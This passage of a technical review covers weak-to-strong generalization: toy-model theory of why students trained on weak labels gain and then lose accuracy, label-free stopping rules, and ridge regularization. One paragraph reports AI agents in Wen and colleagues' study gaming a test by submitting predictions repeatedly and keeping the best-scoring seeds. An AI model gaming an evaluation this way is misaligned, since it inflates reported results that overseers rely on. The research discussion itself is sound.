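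| Type of input | Signal patches | Share of inputs | Supervisor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | Two easy signals | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| Both-signal | One easy, one hard | 30% | Nearly 100% |
| Hard-only | Two hard signals, each with a random sign | 30% | 50% |

The supervisor is a linear network that multiplies every patch by the same weights, adds up the results, and gives the sign of the total as its answer. It can't use the hard signal. For every hard-only input, there is an equally likely one with the same label in which both signals and the noise have the opposite sign. Reversing all the signs also reverses the supervisor's answer, so it is right about exactly one input in each pair. More training therefore can't raise its accuracy on hard-only inputs above 50%, which limits its overall accuracy to 40 + 30 + 15 = 85%. In the simulations, the supervisor trained on 5,000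 correct labels and scored 85.1%.

The student has a layer of ReLU filters, half of which raise its output and half of which lower it. One filter can respond to ν and another to −ν, so the student can recognize the hard signal whatever its sign. Oh and colleagues construct a student of this kind that makes no errors, so the true ceiling is 100%. But the student can also copy the supervisor exactly. If a filter with weights w raises the output and a filter with weights −w lowers it, then

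ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x) = w·x

which is what a linear network computes for each patch. As in the random feature model, nothing about the student's capacity prevents it from imitating its supervisor. It also has no pretraining. It starts from small random weights and trains on the supervisor's answers, given as classes.

### How correct labels teach the hard signal

The supervisor cannot recognize the hard signal, but it correctly labels many inputs that contain it because they also contain the easy signal, which is enough to determine the label. The student therefore trains on examples that pair the hard signal with a correct label.

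Suppose the student trains on 100 inputs in the proportions above. The 30 both-signal inputs contain 30 hard patches, all with correct labels. The 30 hard-only inputs contain 60 hard patches, of which about 30 have correct labels and 30 have wrong ones. At the start of training, every label affects the weights equally, so the correct and wrong labels on hard-only inputs roughly cancel out. The both-signal inputs therefore determine the direction of learning, and they link the hard signal to the right label. Filters that start slightly aligned with ν learn to detect ν, while those that start slightly aligned with −ν learn to detect −ν.

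Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough weakly labelled data, there is an early point in training at which the student gives the true answer on every training example. It fits all the correct labels and contradicts all the wrong ones. Its error on new inputs is also close to zero. The time it takes to reach this point is at most of order

m / [η(2p_e + p_b)‖µ‖²]

where m is the number of filters of each kind, η is the learning rate, p_e and p_b are the shares of easy-only and both-signal inputs, and ‖µ‖ is the length of the easy signal. With the values from the simulations, and leaving out an unknown constant, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. With 20,000 examples that is about 36 epochs, in a run that lasted for 10,000.

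Burns and colleagues attribute the gain to what the student learned in pretraining. In this setting, the gain comes entirely from the mix of inputs, and it would disappear if hard signals never appeared together with easy ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that selecting more examples with both signals could improve weak-to-strong training, although an experimenter would first need a way to find them.

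### Three dataset sizes

The student can lower its loss by learning signals or by memorizing noise. Many inputs share the same signal and all contribute to learning it, but each input has its own noise, which no other input helps the student memorize. Adding data therefore slows memorization but not signal learning.

The update rules show how fast each process begins. Write n for the number of weakly labelled examples, d for the dimension of a patch, σ for the strength of the noise and ‖ν‖ for the length of the hard signal. If we ignore overlaps between different inputs' noise, a filter's response to each kind of patch initially grows in proportion to

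own noise: σ²d/n

easy signal: (p_e + p_b/2)‖µ‖²

hard signal: (p_b/4)‖ν‖²

The simulations used d = 2,000, σ = 0.1, ‖µ‖ = 0.4 and ‖ν‖ = 0.35, so the easy signal's rate is 0.088 in every run. The next table compares the other two rates with the student's outcome.

| Weakly labelled examples | Rate for own noise | Rate for hard signal | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.27 | 0.009 | Ends close to the supervisor's |
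| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.009 | Ends above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | Nears 100% early, then falls to about the supervisor's |

With 75 examples, the student initially memorizes noise about 29 times as fast as it learns the hard signal and three times as fast as it learns the easy one. It reached perfect accuracy on its training labels but learned little that would help on hard-only inputs. With 2,000 examples, it initially memorizes noise about as fast as it learns the hard signal. Its accuracy on the training labels still rose faster than its test accuracy at first, but test accuracy kept rising and overtook the supervisor's. With 20,000 examples, the student initially learns the hard signal nine times as fast as it memorizes noise, and test accuracy rose first.

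Oh and colleagues also prove a result for students that finish fitting a small dataset. It depends on the quantity

n p_b²‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴d)

If this quantity is above a certain constant, the finished student has a low error even though it has fitted every wrong label. If it is below a similar constant, the student's error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs. The quantity is about 0.5 for 75 examples and 13.5 for 2,000, which is consistent with their different outcomes. The lower limit on error here is only 3.6%, compared with the supervisor's 15%, so the theorem shows that a student with too little data keeps a noticeable error, but not that it fails to beat its supervisor.

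In the successful case, the theorem guarantees that the student keeps its gain from the time the training loss becomes small until a very distant time limit. In Wu and Sahai's theory of minimum-norm fits, a student can also keep its gain after fitting every label, but that student has fixed features.

The simulations illustrate these theorems but do not meet all their conditions. For example, one condition requires the dimension to exceed the square of the number of examples used to train the supervisor, which would mean more than 25 million dimensions. The simulations used 2,000. Another condition requires both-signal inputs to be much more common than hard-only ones, but the simulations had equal numbers of each.

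The three runs also differed in length. With a batch size of 256, the run with 2,000 examples made about 16,000 updates over 2,000 epochs, and the run with 20,000 examples made almost 800,000 over 10,000 epochs. Extending the 2,000-example run to almost 800,000 updates would test the prediction that its gain lasts.

### Why the hard signal fades

The theorem for large datasets describes the student only at its early peak. Oh and colleagues observed the later decline in simulations but do not prove it. They explain it intuitively by how much weight the logistic loss gives to labels the student fits and to labels it contradicts.

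Let z be the margin, which is the student's output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). A positive margin means that the student agrees with the label. The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−z)), and the strength with which the example pulls on the student's output is

pull = 1/(1 + e^z)

At the start of training, z is close to zero, so every label has a pull of about 0.5. Suppose the student later answers a group of inputs correctly, with an output of size 4. A correct label on one of these inputs has a margin of 4 and a pull of 0.018, while a wrong label has a margin of −4 and a pull of 0.982, about 55 times as strong.

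In the simulations, about three-quarters of the inputs that contain a hard signal have correct labels. At first, three correct labels outweigh one wrong label. But once the margin reaches 4, the three correct labels have a combined pull of only 0.05, compared with 0.98 for the wrong one. Training then pushes the filters away from the hard signal, and the student starts to lose what it had learned.

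This imbalance does not have to produce wrong answers. If the hard signal were the student's only evidence and every input had the same margin, the pulls would balance when the student gave the correct answer a probability of 75%, leaving it less confident than before but still right. The easy signal prevents this balance, as a simplified calculation shows.

Let E be the student's output from one easy patch and H its output from one hard patch, both measured in the direction of the true label, and ignore the noise. A both-signal input then has a margin of E + H. A hard-only input has a margin of 2H if its label is correct and −2H if its label is wrong. When the two types are equally common, the overall pull on H is proportional to

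1/(1 + e^(E+H)) − tanh(H)

The first term comes from both-signal inputs, which strengthen the response to the hard signal. The second comes from hard-only inputs, which weaken that response whenever H is positive, because their wrong labels then have more effect than their correct ones.

| E | H | Pull from both-signal inputs | Pull from hard-only inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
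| 2 | 0.1 | 0.109 | −0.100 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.016 | −0.100 | −0.083 |

The student learns the hard signal from inputs that contain both signals. As the easy signal grows stronger, the student fits these inputs without the hard signal, so they stop reinforcing it. The remaining influence on the hard signal comes mostly from inputs that contain only that signal, and half of those have wrong labels.

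H shrinks in this calculation but never reaches zero, so the student would still answer hard-only inputs correctly if nothing else affected its output. But the hard signal doesn't distinguish hard-only inputs with wrong labels from those with correct ones, so the student has to use the noise patch to fit the wrong labels. Once its response to the noise outweighs its shrinking response to the hard signal, its answers to new hard-only inputs are close to guesses. Its overall accuracy then falls to about 85%, which matches the plateau in the simulations.

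The run with 2,000 examples avoids this sequence because memorization starts early. The student begins using the noise in mislabeled examples to fit their wrong labels while it is still learning the hard signal, so it never strongly contradicts a large group of labels. This explains how a tenfold increase in data could make the student worse at the end of training even though it improved the best checkpoint.

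It is less clear whether the decline is imitation overfitting or memorization. The supervisor's answers to hard-only inputs also depend on the noise. When the two hard signals have opposite signs, they cancel in the supervisor's output and the noise alone determines the answer. The student might learn the supervisor's linear rule for the noise and apply it to new inputs, or it might memorize the noise in each training example. Either would bring its accuracy back to about 85%.

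Measuring how often the student agrees with the supervisor on new inputs would distinguish the two cases. A student that had learned the supervisor's rule would agree on nearly 100% of inputs. A student whose guesses on hard-only inputs were independent of the supervisor's would agree on about 85%, which is the 70% that contain an easy signal plus half of the other 30%. Oh et al. plot accuracy on the training labels and on the test set, which does not distinguish the two cases. But they report that the student's accuracy sometimes ended below the supervisor's, which pure imitation could not cause.

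The proposed mechanism would also be easy to check in artificial data, where the hard signal ν is known exactly. If the explanation is right, the filters' response to ν should shrink after accuracy peaks. If that response stays constant while accuracy falls, growing responses to noise must be the only cause.

### Dim digits and noisy borders

Oh and colleagues also ran experiments on real images, using a modified version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their original brightness, so that dim digits acted as a hard signal and bright digits as an easy one. They also replaced the border of every image with random noise. After joining the images in pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones, they trained the models to tell even pairs from odd pairs.

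The supervisor had a single hidden layer and was trained on 500 correctly labelled examples. The student was a larger convolutional network. Unlike the linear supervisor's architecture, this supervisor's architecture does not prevent it from detecting the hard signal, so the experiment only loosely resembles the theory. The accuracies below are means over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Weakly labelled examples | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Difference in means |
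|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 ± 0.45 | 84.62 ± 3.95 | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 ± 0.13 | 88.34 ± 1.28 | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 ± 1.50 | 88.46 ± 2.85 | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69 ± 0.52 | 87.44 ± 2.73 | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 ± 1.39 | 86.55 ± 1.22 | +0.69 |

As expected, the mean gain appears as data increases and then shrinks. But with only five runs per row, most of the differences are uncertain. If the supervisor's and student's scores vary independently, the gain at 1,000 examples is about four times its standard error, which is strong evidence that it is real. The gain at 2,500 examples is smaller than its standard error. The drop in the gain from 2.41 to 0.69 points is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

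All the students trained for 300 epochs with one update per epoch, so students with more data did not get more updates. But the experiment varied the amount of data, not the duration of training, so it provides no evidence that any student's accuracy rose and then fell. A student with 2,500 examples might have peaked before epoch 300, as the theory suggests, or might still have been improving.

### Pretraining length and finetuning length

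Two papers from May 2026 analyse students that start with useful pretraining, which the networks of Oh and colleagues lack. One of them, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reports a curve that resembles a training curve, but its horizontal axis shows how much pretraining the student had. The researchers took 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, two open language models. They trained each checkpoint as a student on 4,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, labelled by a supervisor with about 1 billion parameters.

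Weak-to-strong generalization essentially failed for Pythia students from about the first 15 checkpoints. Accuracy then rose rapidly as pretraining continued, before it levelled off and fluctuated. The pattern was similar for both model families and on both the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets.

Each point on these curves is a separate student finetuned for a single epoch of 250 updates. At the plateau, further pretraining no longer improves a student finetuned this briefly. The curves don't show what would happen if one of those students trained for longer on its weak labels.

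The students also kept their pretrained networks frozen and trained only a linear layer on top, so finetuning could not change their features. Over the first 50 checkpoints, a student's accuracy correlated with how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the model's activations, and the classifier's accuracy accounted for between 44% and 90% of the variation. The relationship may be this strong because the student is itself a linear classifier on the same network. For OLMo on the helpfulness data, pretraining loss predicted student accuracy slightly better than the classifier's accuracy did.

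The paper's theory does address finetuning length. In this theory the correct answer depends on one direction in a space with d dimensions, and training rotates the student's own direction. A student that starts in a random direction learns almost nothing from a number of examples proportional to d, even if the labels are correct. Pretraining helps by starting the student close enough to the correct direction. After T steps, its expected squared distance from that direction is then at most

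r^T D₀ + (1 − r^T) D∞

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. Here r is slightly below 1, D₀ is a limit on the starting distance, and D∞ is a smaller number that depends on the learning rate and the supervisor's bias.

This bound falls steadily from D₀ to D∞ as training continues. It allows a decline but does not predict one, because the true distance can be anywhere below the bound. With D₀ = 0.6 and D∞ = 0.4, for example, a student's distance could fall to 0.1 and then rise to 0.4 without violating the theorem.

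There is also reason to expect some drift, because the supervisor in this model is another direction the student could adopt, and doing so would give the student zero loss on the weak labels. The theorem covers only a number of steps proportional to d, so it does not show where the student would end up after much longer training.

The paper's simulation goes beyond the bound. It used 200 dimensions, a supervisor whose direction had a correlation of 0.5 with the correct one, and students that started with correlations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The student that started at 0.1 never beat the supervisor in 2,000 steps. The students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 improved quickly and then levelled off. The paper also describes students' error slowly returning towards the supervisor's with excessive training, and attributes this to overfitting on the supervisor's systematic errors.

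Part of the gain in this simulation came from pretraining, because the two best students were already more accurate than their supervisor before they saw a weak label. The squared distance between two directions is 2 − 2 × correlation, so the supervisor's distance from the correct direction is 1.0, while these students started at 0.77 and 0.45. Longer finetuning could therefore have caused their late decline by erasing what they learned from the weak labels, the advantage they brought from pretraining, or both.

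### Gradient descent on a reward model

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) follows a pretrained student whose features change over many steps of finetuning. The student is a two-layer reward model. The true reward is a sum of components, one for each task, and each component depends on a single direction in the input. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to an s-dimensional subspace, where s is much smaller than the input dimension d, but has not identified the direction itself.

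The supervisor is a small network specialized in one of the tasks. At each step, the student sees a fresh input drawn almost entirely from that task's subspace and trains on a transformed version of the supervisor's output. Awano and Suzuki prove that after on the order of s^1.5 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, a constant share of the neurons for that task point almost exactly in the right direction. The number of steps does not depend on d. In their simulation, where s is 128 and d is 1,024, s^1.5 is about 1,450.

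Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student's features for other tasks are largely intact when training ends. This requires the other tasks to have more neurons than the target task, a smaller weight in the reward, or both. They present the result as a theoretical justification for early stopping, which they connect with the overfitting that Burns and colleagues observed.

The connection is loose because the theorems do not include a decline that early stopping could prevent. They describe the student after a planned number of steps and do not cover further training. The preservation result also concerns the loss of other abilities, whereas the OpenAI students became less accurate on the task they were training for.

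The theorem does not show that the student beats its supervisor on the target task. The student's guaranteed precision in finding the target direction is no better than the supervisor's, up to constant and logarithmic factors, so PGR on that task could be zero throughout. The student's proven advantage is that it learns the target direction while keeping features that the supervisor never had for other tasks.

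The training rule also leaves out the mechanism that Oh and colleagues propose. Each update is proportional to the transformed label, not to the difference between the label and the student's output, so a label that the student contradicts affects the update no more than a label of the same size that it already fits. Even if the supervisor made many mistakes, the influence of those mistakes would not grow as the student became more confident.

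The simulation ran for 10,000 steps with two tasks. Target neurons that started with enough alignment reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, where 1 is perfect, and neurons for the other task kept an alignment close to 1.0 with their own direction. Awano and Suzuki contrast this with ordinary finetuning on the target task's true reward, with inputs from the whole space. They prove that this finetuning can redirect neurons from one task to another when the two tasks have similar directions. In a simulation of 20 million steps, neurons for the second task reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction before the target neurons had finished learning.

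This supports the earlier suggestion that finetuning can damage what a model learned in pretraining even when the labels contain no systematic errors. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, since the two methods also differ in their inputs and how they transform the labels.

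## Deciding when to stop without correct labels

Oracle stopping can measure how much accuracy a run lost, but it needs the correct answers. Burns and colleagues therefore do not count it as a valid method.

Even when correct answers exist, a test set used to choose a checkpoint no longer gives an unbiased score for it. Wen and colleagues saw an extreme version of this problem when they let their AI agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. One tactic was to train with many random seeds, keep the model with the best score and use it to train the next one, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set. Wen and colleagues also tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding datasets not used in the search. One method worked on both, but the other failed on coding.

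### What held-out weak labels can detect

In OpenAI's language runs, weak-label stopping selected the checkpoint that agreed most often with the supervisor on held-out questions. Agreement falls both when the student corrects the supervisor's errors and when it makes new errors where the supervisor was right, but corrections raise accuracy and new errors lower it. So of two checkpoints, the rule selects the more accurate one if they differ more in the number of new errors than in the number of corrections, and the less accurate one if they differ more in corrections.

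Early in training, the student quickly stops making errors of its own, so the rule correctly favours more training. Later, memorization adds new errors on held-out questions, so the rule selects an earlier checkpoint. Imitation mainly removes the student's corrections of the weak supervisor's errors, so the rule keeps selecting later checkpoints.

The two-component example from the random feature model shows this failure exactly. The student's squared distance from its supervisor at time t is

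e^(−2t) + 0.25e^(−0.1t)

Both terms keep shrinking throughout training, so the last checkpoint always looks best, even though the student's true error is lowest near t = 3.2. But the distance starts to shrink more slowly around that time, because the student has almost finished learning the target and has only the slow component left to learn. An experimenter could therefore stop training when the distance is shrinking more slowly than some threshold rate.

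| Stop when improvement falls below | Stopping time | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.02 | 3.4 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 0.034 |
| 0.005 | 16.1 | 0.076 |
| 0.001 | 32.2 | 0.160 |

The supervisor's error is 0.25, so every threshold in the table preserves some gain, but the lowest one gives up more than half of it. The weak labels don't show which threshold is best. They also can't show whether the strong model learned the target or the supervisor's error first. If it learned the error first, stopping at the slowdown would be a bad choice.

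Noise in the validation score can also end training while the underlying score is still rising. *Critical-State RL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives a toy example in which the score available during training only rises, while the true reward peaks at 0.565 on step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. Training stops after four evaluations without improvement, and each evaluation includes random noise. Over 400 simulated runs, stopping on the true reward ended training at step 9.2 on average, with a reward of 0.560. Stopping on the misleading score ended it at step 19.0 on average, with a true reward of 0.547.

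The misleading score worked fairly well because it flattened out, and noise then hid its small improvements. Without noise, the rule would never have stopped training. A larger, more precise validation set could therefore make weak-label stopping worse if imitation is the problem.

In OpenAI's language runs, stopping based on weak labels gave a PGR about 5 points higher than training to the end. The rule may have detected memorization in the second epoch, or it may have picked earlier checkpoints by chance once agreement with the weak labels had levelled off. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

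### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI used weak-label stopping with two open models, training Llama 3 8B as the student on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B. To decide when to stop, it measured the student's fit to held-out weak labels by ROC AUC. Training ran for three epochs with a batch size of 32. EleutherAI used low-rank finetuning, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them.

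Four of the 25 datasets were uninformative because the supervisor, student and ceiling model all scored above 0.999. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21, so stopping based on weak labels is compatible with a consistent gain. However, EleutherAI did not publish a comparison with the best or last checkpoint, so we can't tell how much the stopping rule helped or hurt.

Choosing when to stop without correct labels may have lowered the accuracy of EleutherAI's student only slightly. The student had 16 times as many parameters as the supervisor. EleutherAI assumes that pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count, which would make the compute gap about 256-fold. This is far below OpenAI's largest gaps, and OpenAI's students typically kept improving when the gap was small. EleutherAI's default loss also rewarded confident answers, and rewarding confidence reduced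 the decline in OpenAI's language runs. But EleutherAI trained for three epochs and OpenAI for two, so EleutherAI's student had more time to imitate or memorize. Scoring every checkpoint on the existing test set would show how much accuracy the student lost.

EleutherAI concludes that humans supervising a superhuman model would still need some kind of validation set, with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

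### A small set of trusted labels

Experts could provide such a signal by carefully answering a random sample of the questions. Suppose they supply 400 trusted labels and the student's accuracy is about 70%. The standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3/400) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

Training past the best stopping point may lower accuracy by only a few points. If the supervisor and ceiling are 20 accuracy points apart, the gains from using correct labels to choose when to stop in OpenAI's runs correspond to about 3 points on language tasks and 1 point in reward modelling.

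Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions is more precise. The next table again assumes that the checkpoints differ on 10% of questions and that the errors are roughly normally distributed.

| Trusted labels | Standard error of one accuracy | Standard error of the difference | Chance of choosing the better checkpoint if it leads by 3 points | Chance if it leads by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
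| 100 | 4.6 points | 3.2 points | 83% | 62% |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 1.6 points | 97% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 point | 0.7 points | Over 99% | 92% |

With 400 labels, an experimenter could usually detect a 3-point decline between two checkpoints, but would often miss a 1-point decline. With dozens of checkpoints, the top scorer is more likely to have come first by luck, so it makes sense to compare a few widely spaced ones. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal checkpoints also reduces performance only slightly.

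The trusted questions must include the kind that the student gets worse at. In the networks of Oh and colleagues, according to the proposed explanation, almost all of the decline occurs on inputs that contain only the hard signal. If the experts could label only inputs with an easy signal, the student would score close to 100% throughout training and the scores would not show the decline. Trusted labels may often have this limitation, because people are most certain about easy questions.

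*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses trusted labels in astronomy, where a network has to separate genuine short-lived events from false detections. Some of the training examples labelled false are genuine. The researchers therefore choose the checkpoint that least often rejects events they inserted themselves, because those events have the most trustworthy labels. This makes them less likely to choose a checkpoint that has memorized the bad labels, but it also favours networks that accept too much, since a network that accepted every detection would get a perfect score.

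An experimenter could also train the student on trusted labels or use them to correct the weak labels. A fair test of using trusted labels to decide when to stop training would compare it with these alternatives, with the same number of labels for each.

### Choosing the training length in advance

A fixed training budget needs no validation labels. Yao and colleagues limited training to one epoch, which was 125 updates in one version of their study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). But an epoch is an arbitrary limit because its length depends on the size of the dataset, and the performance of some of OpenAI's reward-modelling students peaked well before the end of one.

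Theory can suggest when to stop if the supervisor's error and the target's eigenvalue are roughly known. Oliveira and Paquette recommend stopping at time [log m + log(1/L)]/λ, which is 13.8 for a supervisor of width m = 10,000 with an error of L = 0.01 and a target with eigenvalue λ = 1. Overestimating L by a factor of ten would shorten training by only 17%, to 11.5. Overestimating λ by the same factor would shorten it to 1.4 and leave the student with an error of about 0.07, seven times its supervisor's. The eigenvalue therefore matters more, but estimating it requires some knowledge of the correct answers.

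Developers can also find a good training length on tasks with correct answers and reuse it on tasks without them. Burns and colleagues tuned the settings of their methods this way, using smaller models and 8 of the 22 language datasets. Training length may transfer less well, because accuracy starts to fall earlier when the compute gap is large. A length chosen with small students could be too long for large ones, so the tuning experiments should use compute gaps similar to the one in the final training run.

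### Signals from the student's own predictions

Some rules for when to stop training on noisy labels need neither correct labels nor a held-out set. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes Label Wave, which counts how many training examples the network classifies differently from one epoch to the next.

1. Early in training, the count falls as the network learns simple patterns.
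2. The count rises when the network starts fitting wrong labels, because this disrupts its predictions on other examples too.
3. It falls again as the network memorizes the labels.

Label Wave smooths the count over several epochs and selects the checkpoint at the first minimum. Yuan and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong. The selected checkpoint's accuracy was always within 1 percentage point of the best checkpoint's. This was also true when the label errors depended on the image, and such errors resemble a weak supervisor's more than random flips do.

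Label Wave also beat using held-out noisy labels to decide when to stop. With 40% random label errors, it reached 81.61% accuracy, compared with 80.29% when 5% of the data was held out and 77.38% when 30% was. Some of this advantage comes from training on more data, because Label Wave doesn't need to hold any out.

These results are encouraging, but the decline can be much larger in image classifiers than in language models. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits with 40% of the labels wrong. Test accuracy peaked at 96.5% after about five epochs and fell to 65.9% by epoch 200. A stopping rule that missed the peak by 1 point would avoid almost all of that loss, whereas the same miss in OpenAI's reward-modelling runs could cancel the whole benefit of stopping early.

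Baygorrea and Gomes also tested a rule based on statistical complexity, which is low when a network's predictions are either uniform or certain and higher in between. Stopping at peak complexity worked about as well as established rules when up to 40% of labels were randomly wrong, but much worse at 60% or more. When every wrong label was instead the next class in a fixed order, complexity peaked within the first two epochs, and other rules did better. The rule may therefore work poorly under weak supervision, where errors also follow patterns.

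Even label-free rules have settings that someone has to choose. Baygorrea and Gomes compared 16 such rules, including nine versions of Label Wave with different amounts of smoothing and patience. They ranked the rules using correct labels and did not test whether noisy labels would be enough to identify the best one.

It is also unclear whether Label Wave would detect imitation. In the two-component example, the squared speed at which the student's output changes is

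e^(−2t) + 0.000625e^(−0.1t)

This has no minimum to stop at, because both terms always fall. The same is true of any student with fixed features that follows gradient flow from zero, since each component slows exponentially. The number of predictions that change class could still rise for a while, because a predicted class changes only when an output crosses a decision boundary. But a student can imitate its supervisor without the burst of instability that Label Wave relies on.

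Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if training has no such unstable period, for example because few labels are wrong or regularization is strong. They suggest that early stopping may be unnecessary then. Results in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise* support this, since the larger image classifiers performed best after fitting all the random labels. The argument is weaker when the supervisor makes systematic errors, because the student's accuracy can fall while its predictions change smoothly.

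*Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion* (2022) compares copies of a model that start from different initial weights. A measure of the distance between the copies follows an L-shaped curve during training, and the method stops training at the bend. Copies of a pretrained student normally start from the same weights, so an experimenter would have to vary something else, such as the new final layer. The bend might also mark only the end of fast learning, whether or not the student had learned the right thing.

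For preference tasks, the student's consistency could provide another signal. One method found by Wen and colleagues' agents checks whether the student prefers the same reply when the two replies swap places. It calculates a score on 200 unlabelled examples, which is higher when the student's answers are both consistent and confident. The agents used the score to adjust the student's weights, but an experimenter could also calculate it at each checkpoint. The score would miss some learned errors, since a student that always preferred the longer reply would be perfectly consistent.

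No published work seems to have tested these label-free rules on weak-to-strong tasks. A direct test would apply each rule to a weak-to-strong training run, then compare the checkpoint it picks with the best and last checkpoints.

### Checkpoints and complete short runs

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not always equivalent to a complete short run. Many training runs gradually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If it falls linearly to zero over 1,000 updates, it is still at half its starting value at update 500. A run planned for 500 updates would have lowered it to zero by then.

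The two models have also had different amounts of training, even though both have made 500 updates. The learning rates across those updates add up to about 375 times the starting rate for the checkpoint from the long run, compared with 250 for the complete short run. This total corresponds to training time in gradient flow, so by that measure the checkpoint has trained for 50% longer.

Large updates also make the weights fluctuate. Lowering the learning rate usually reduces this fluctuation and improves accuracy, so the best checkpoint in a long run may be less accurate than a complete run of the right length. Late in a long run, the benefit of smaller updates can also hide some of the harm from imitation, and accuracy could look flat while the student was still learning its supervisor's errors.

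A constant learning rate avoids this problem. If the data come in the same order and no other setting depends on the planned length of the run, the checkpoint at update 500 is exactly the model that a 500-update run would produce. Yuan and colleagues used a constant rate in their basic setup. Neither Burns and colleagues nor EleutherAI describes a learning-rate schedule, so it is unclear whether their checkpoints were equivalent to complete short runs.

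*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise* includes image experiments in which the learning rate falls and then stays constant for a long time, which shows the effect of further training at a constant rate. The larger networks still performed best after fitting the random labels.

Researchers could train the same weak-to-strong student for one-eighth, one-quarter, one-half and all of the planned updates, completing the learning-rate decay in each run. Together, the four runs would use less than twice as much compute as the longest one. If a shorter run reliably produced a more accurate student, an unfinished decay could not explain the difference.

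## Regularization as an alternative to stopping early

Early stopping interrupts training before the student has fully adopted the supervisor's errors. Explicit regularization instead changes the training objective, so the student can train to convergence and still differ from its supervisor. This would suit an experimenter who has no correct answers and cannot tell when accuracy peaks. In solvable models, a simple penalty on the weights can preserve much of the gain. When OpenAI tried similar methods on language models in 2023, most made no significant difference.

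### What a ridge penalty does to each component

A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. For a student with fixed features and unlimited weak labels, a short calculation gives the penalty's effect on each component.

1. To put a coefficient of c on an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, the student needs weights whose squares add up to at least c²/λ. A component with a small eigenvalue therefore costs more.
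2. If the component has coefficient a in the weak labels, the student chooses c to minimize (c − a)² + κc²/λ, where κ is the strength of the penalty.
3. Setting the derivative to zero gives

c = a × λ/(λ + κ)

The penalty hardly affects components whose eigenvalues are much larger than κ, and it almost removes those whose eigenvalues are much smaller. A student also learns the small-eigenvalue components slowly, so the penalty and early stopping suppress the same parts of the labels.

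In the two-component example, where the target's eigenvalue is 1 and that of the supervisor's error is 0.05, the converged student's error is

(κ/(1 + κ))² + 0.25(0.05/(0.05 + κ))²

| Penalty κ | Share of the target kept | Share of the supervisor's error copied | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 83% | 0.174 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 50% | 0.065 |
| 0.14 | 88% | 26% | 0.032 |
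| 0.5 | 67% | 9% | 0.113 |
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.251 |

The best penalty is close to 0.14 and gives an error of about 0.032. That is roughly an eighth of the supervisor's 0.25, but more than four times the 0.007 the student reaches at the best stopping time.

Early stopping does better than a penalty here because it separates the target from the supervisor's error more sharply. Oliveira and Paquette describe it as a spectral cutoff, in which the student learns the components up to the target's degree while the others barely change. At t = 3.3, the student has learned 96% of the target and 15% of the supervisor's error. A penalty weak enough to keep 96% of the target would also keep 57% of the error.

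### The penalized student over time

The penalty has the advantage later in training. Under gradient flow with a ridge penalty, a component's coefficient at time t is

c(t) = a × λ/(λ + κ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + κ)t))

| Time | Error without a penalty | Error with κ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.163 |
| 3.3 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| 30 | 0.151 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.247 | 0.032 |

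The penalized student's error falls to 0.022 near t = 4.5, then rises to 0.032 and stays there. The penalty limits this rise but doesn't prevent it, and the student keeps most of its gain however long training lasts.

The student without a penalty is ahead until about t = 8, so a short experiment would suggest that regularization does harm, while a long one would show that it helps.

The experimenter also has to choose the penalty strength, κ. In this example, the converged student's error stays below 0.05 for κ between about 0.07 and 0.26, a fourfold range, while without a penalty it stays below 0.05 for stopping times between about 1.5 and 12, an eightfold range. Held-out weak labels would be a poor guide to κ because the converged student's distance from its supervisor grows steadily with κ, so selecting the student that best matches those labels would always mean using no penalty. Regularization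 therefore replaces the choice of a stopping time with the choice of a penalty strength, and both are hard to make without correct answers.

### When ridge does as well as early stopping, or better

The two methods do not always rank in this order. If all the eigenvalues were equal, both methods would multiply the supervisor's whole output by a single number, and their best errors would be identical.

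Ridge can also do better than early stopping. Suppose that the target and the supervisor's error are independent within each component, with average squares s and r. The factor s/(s + r) then gives the lowest average error. If s is proportional to the eigenvalue and r is the same in every component, ridge with the best penalty applies exactly this factor throughout, so no stopping time can give a lower average error.

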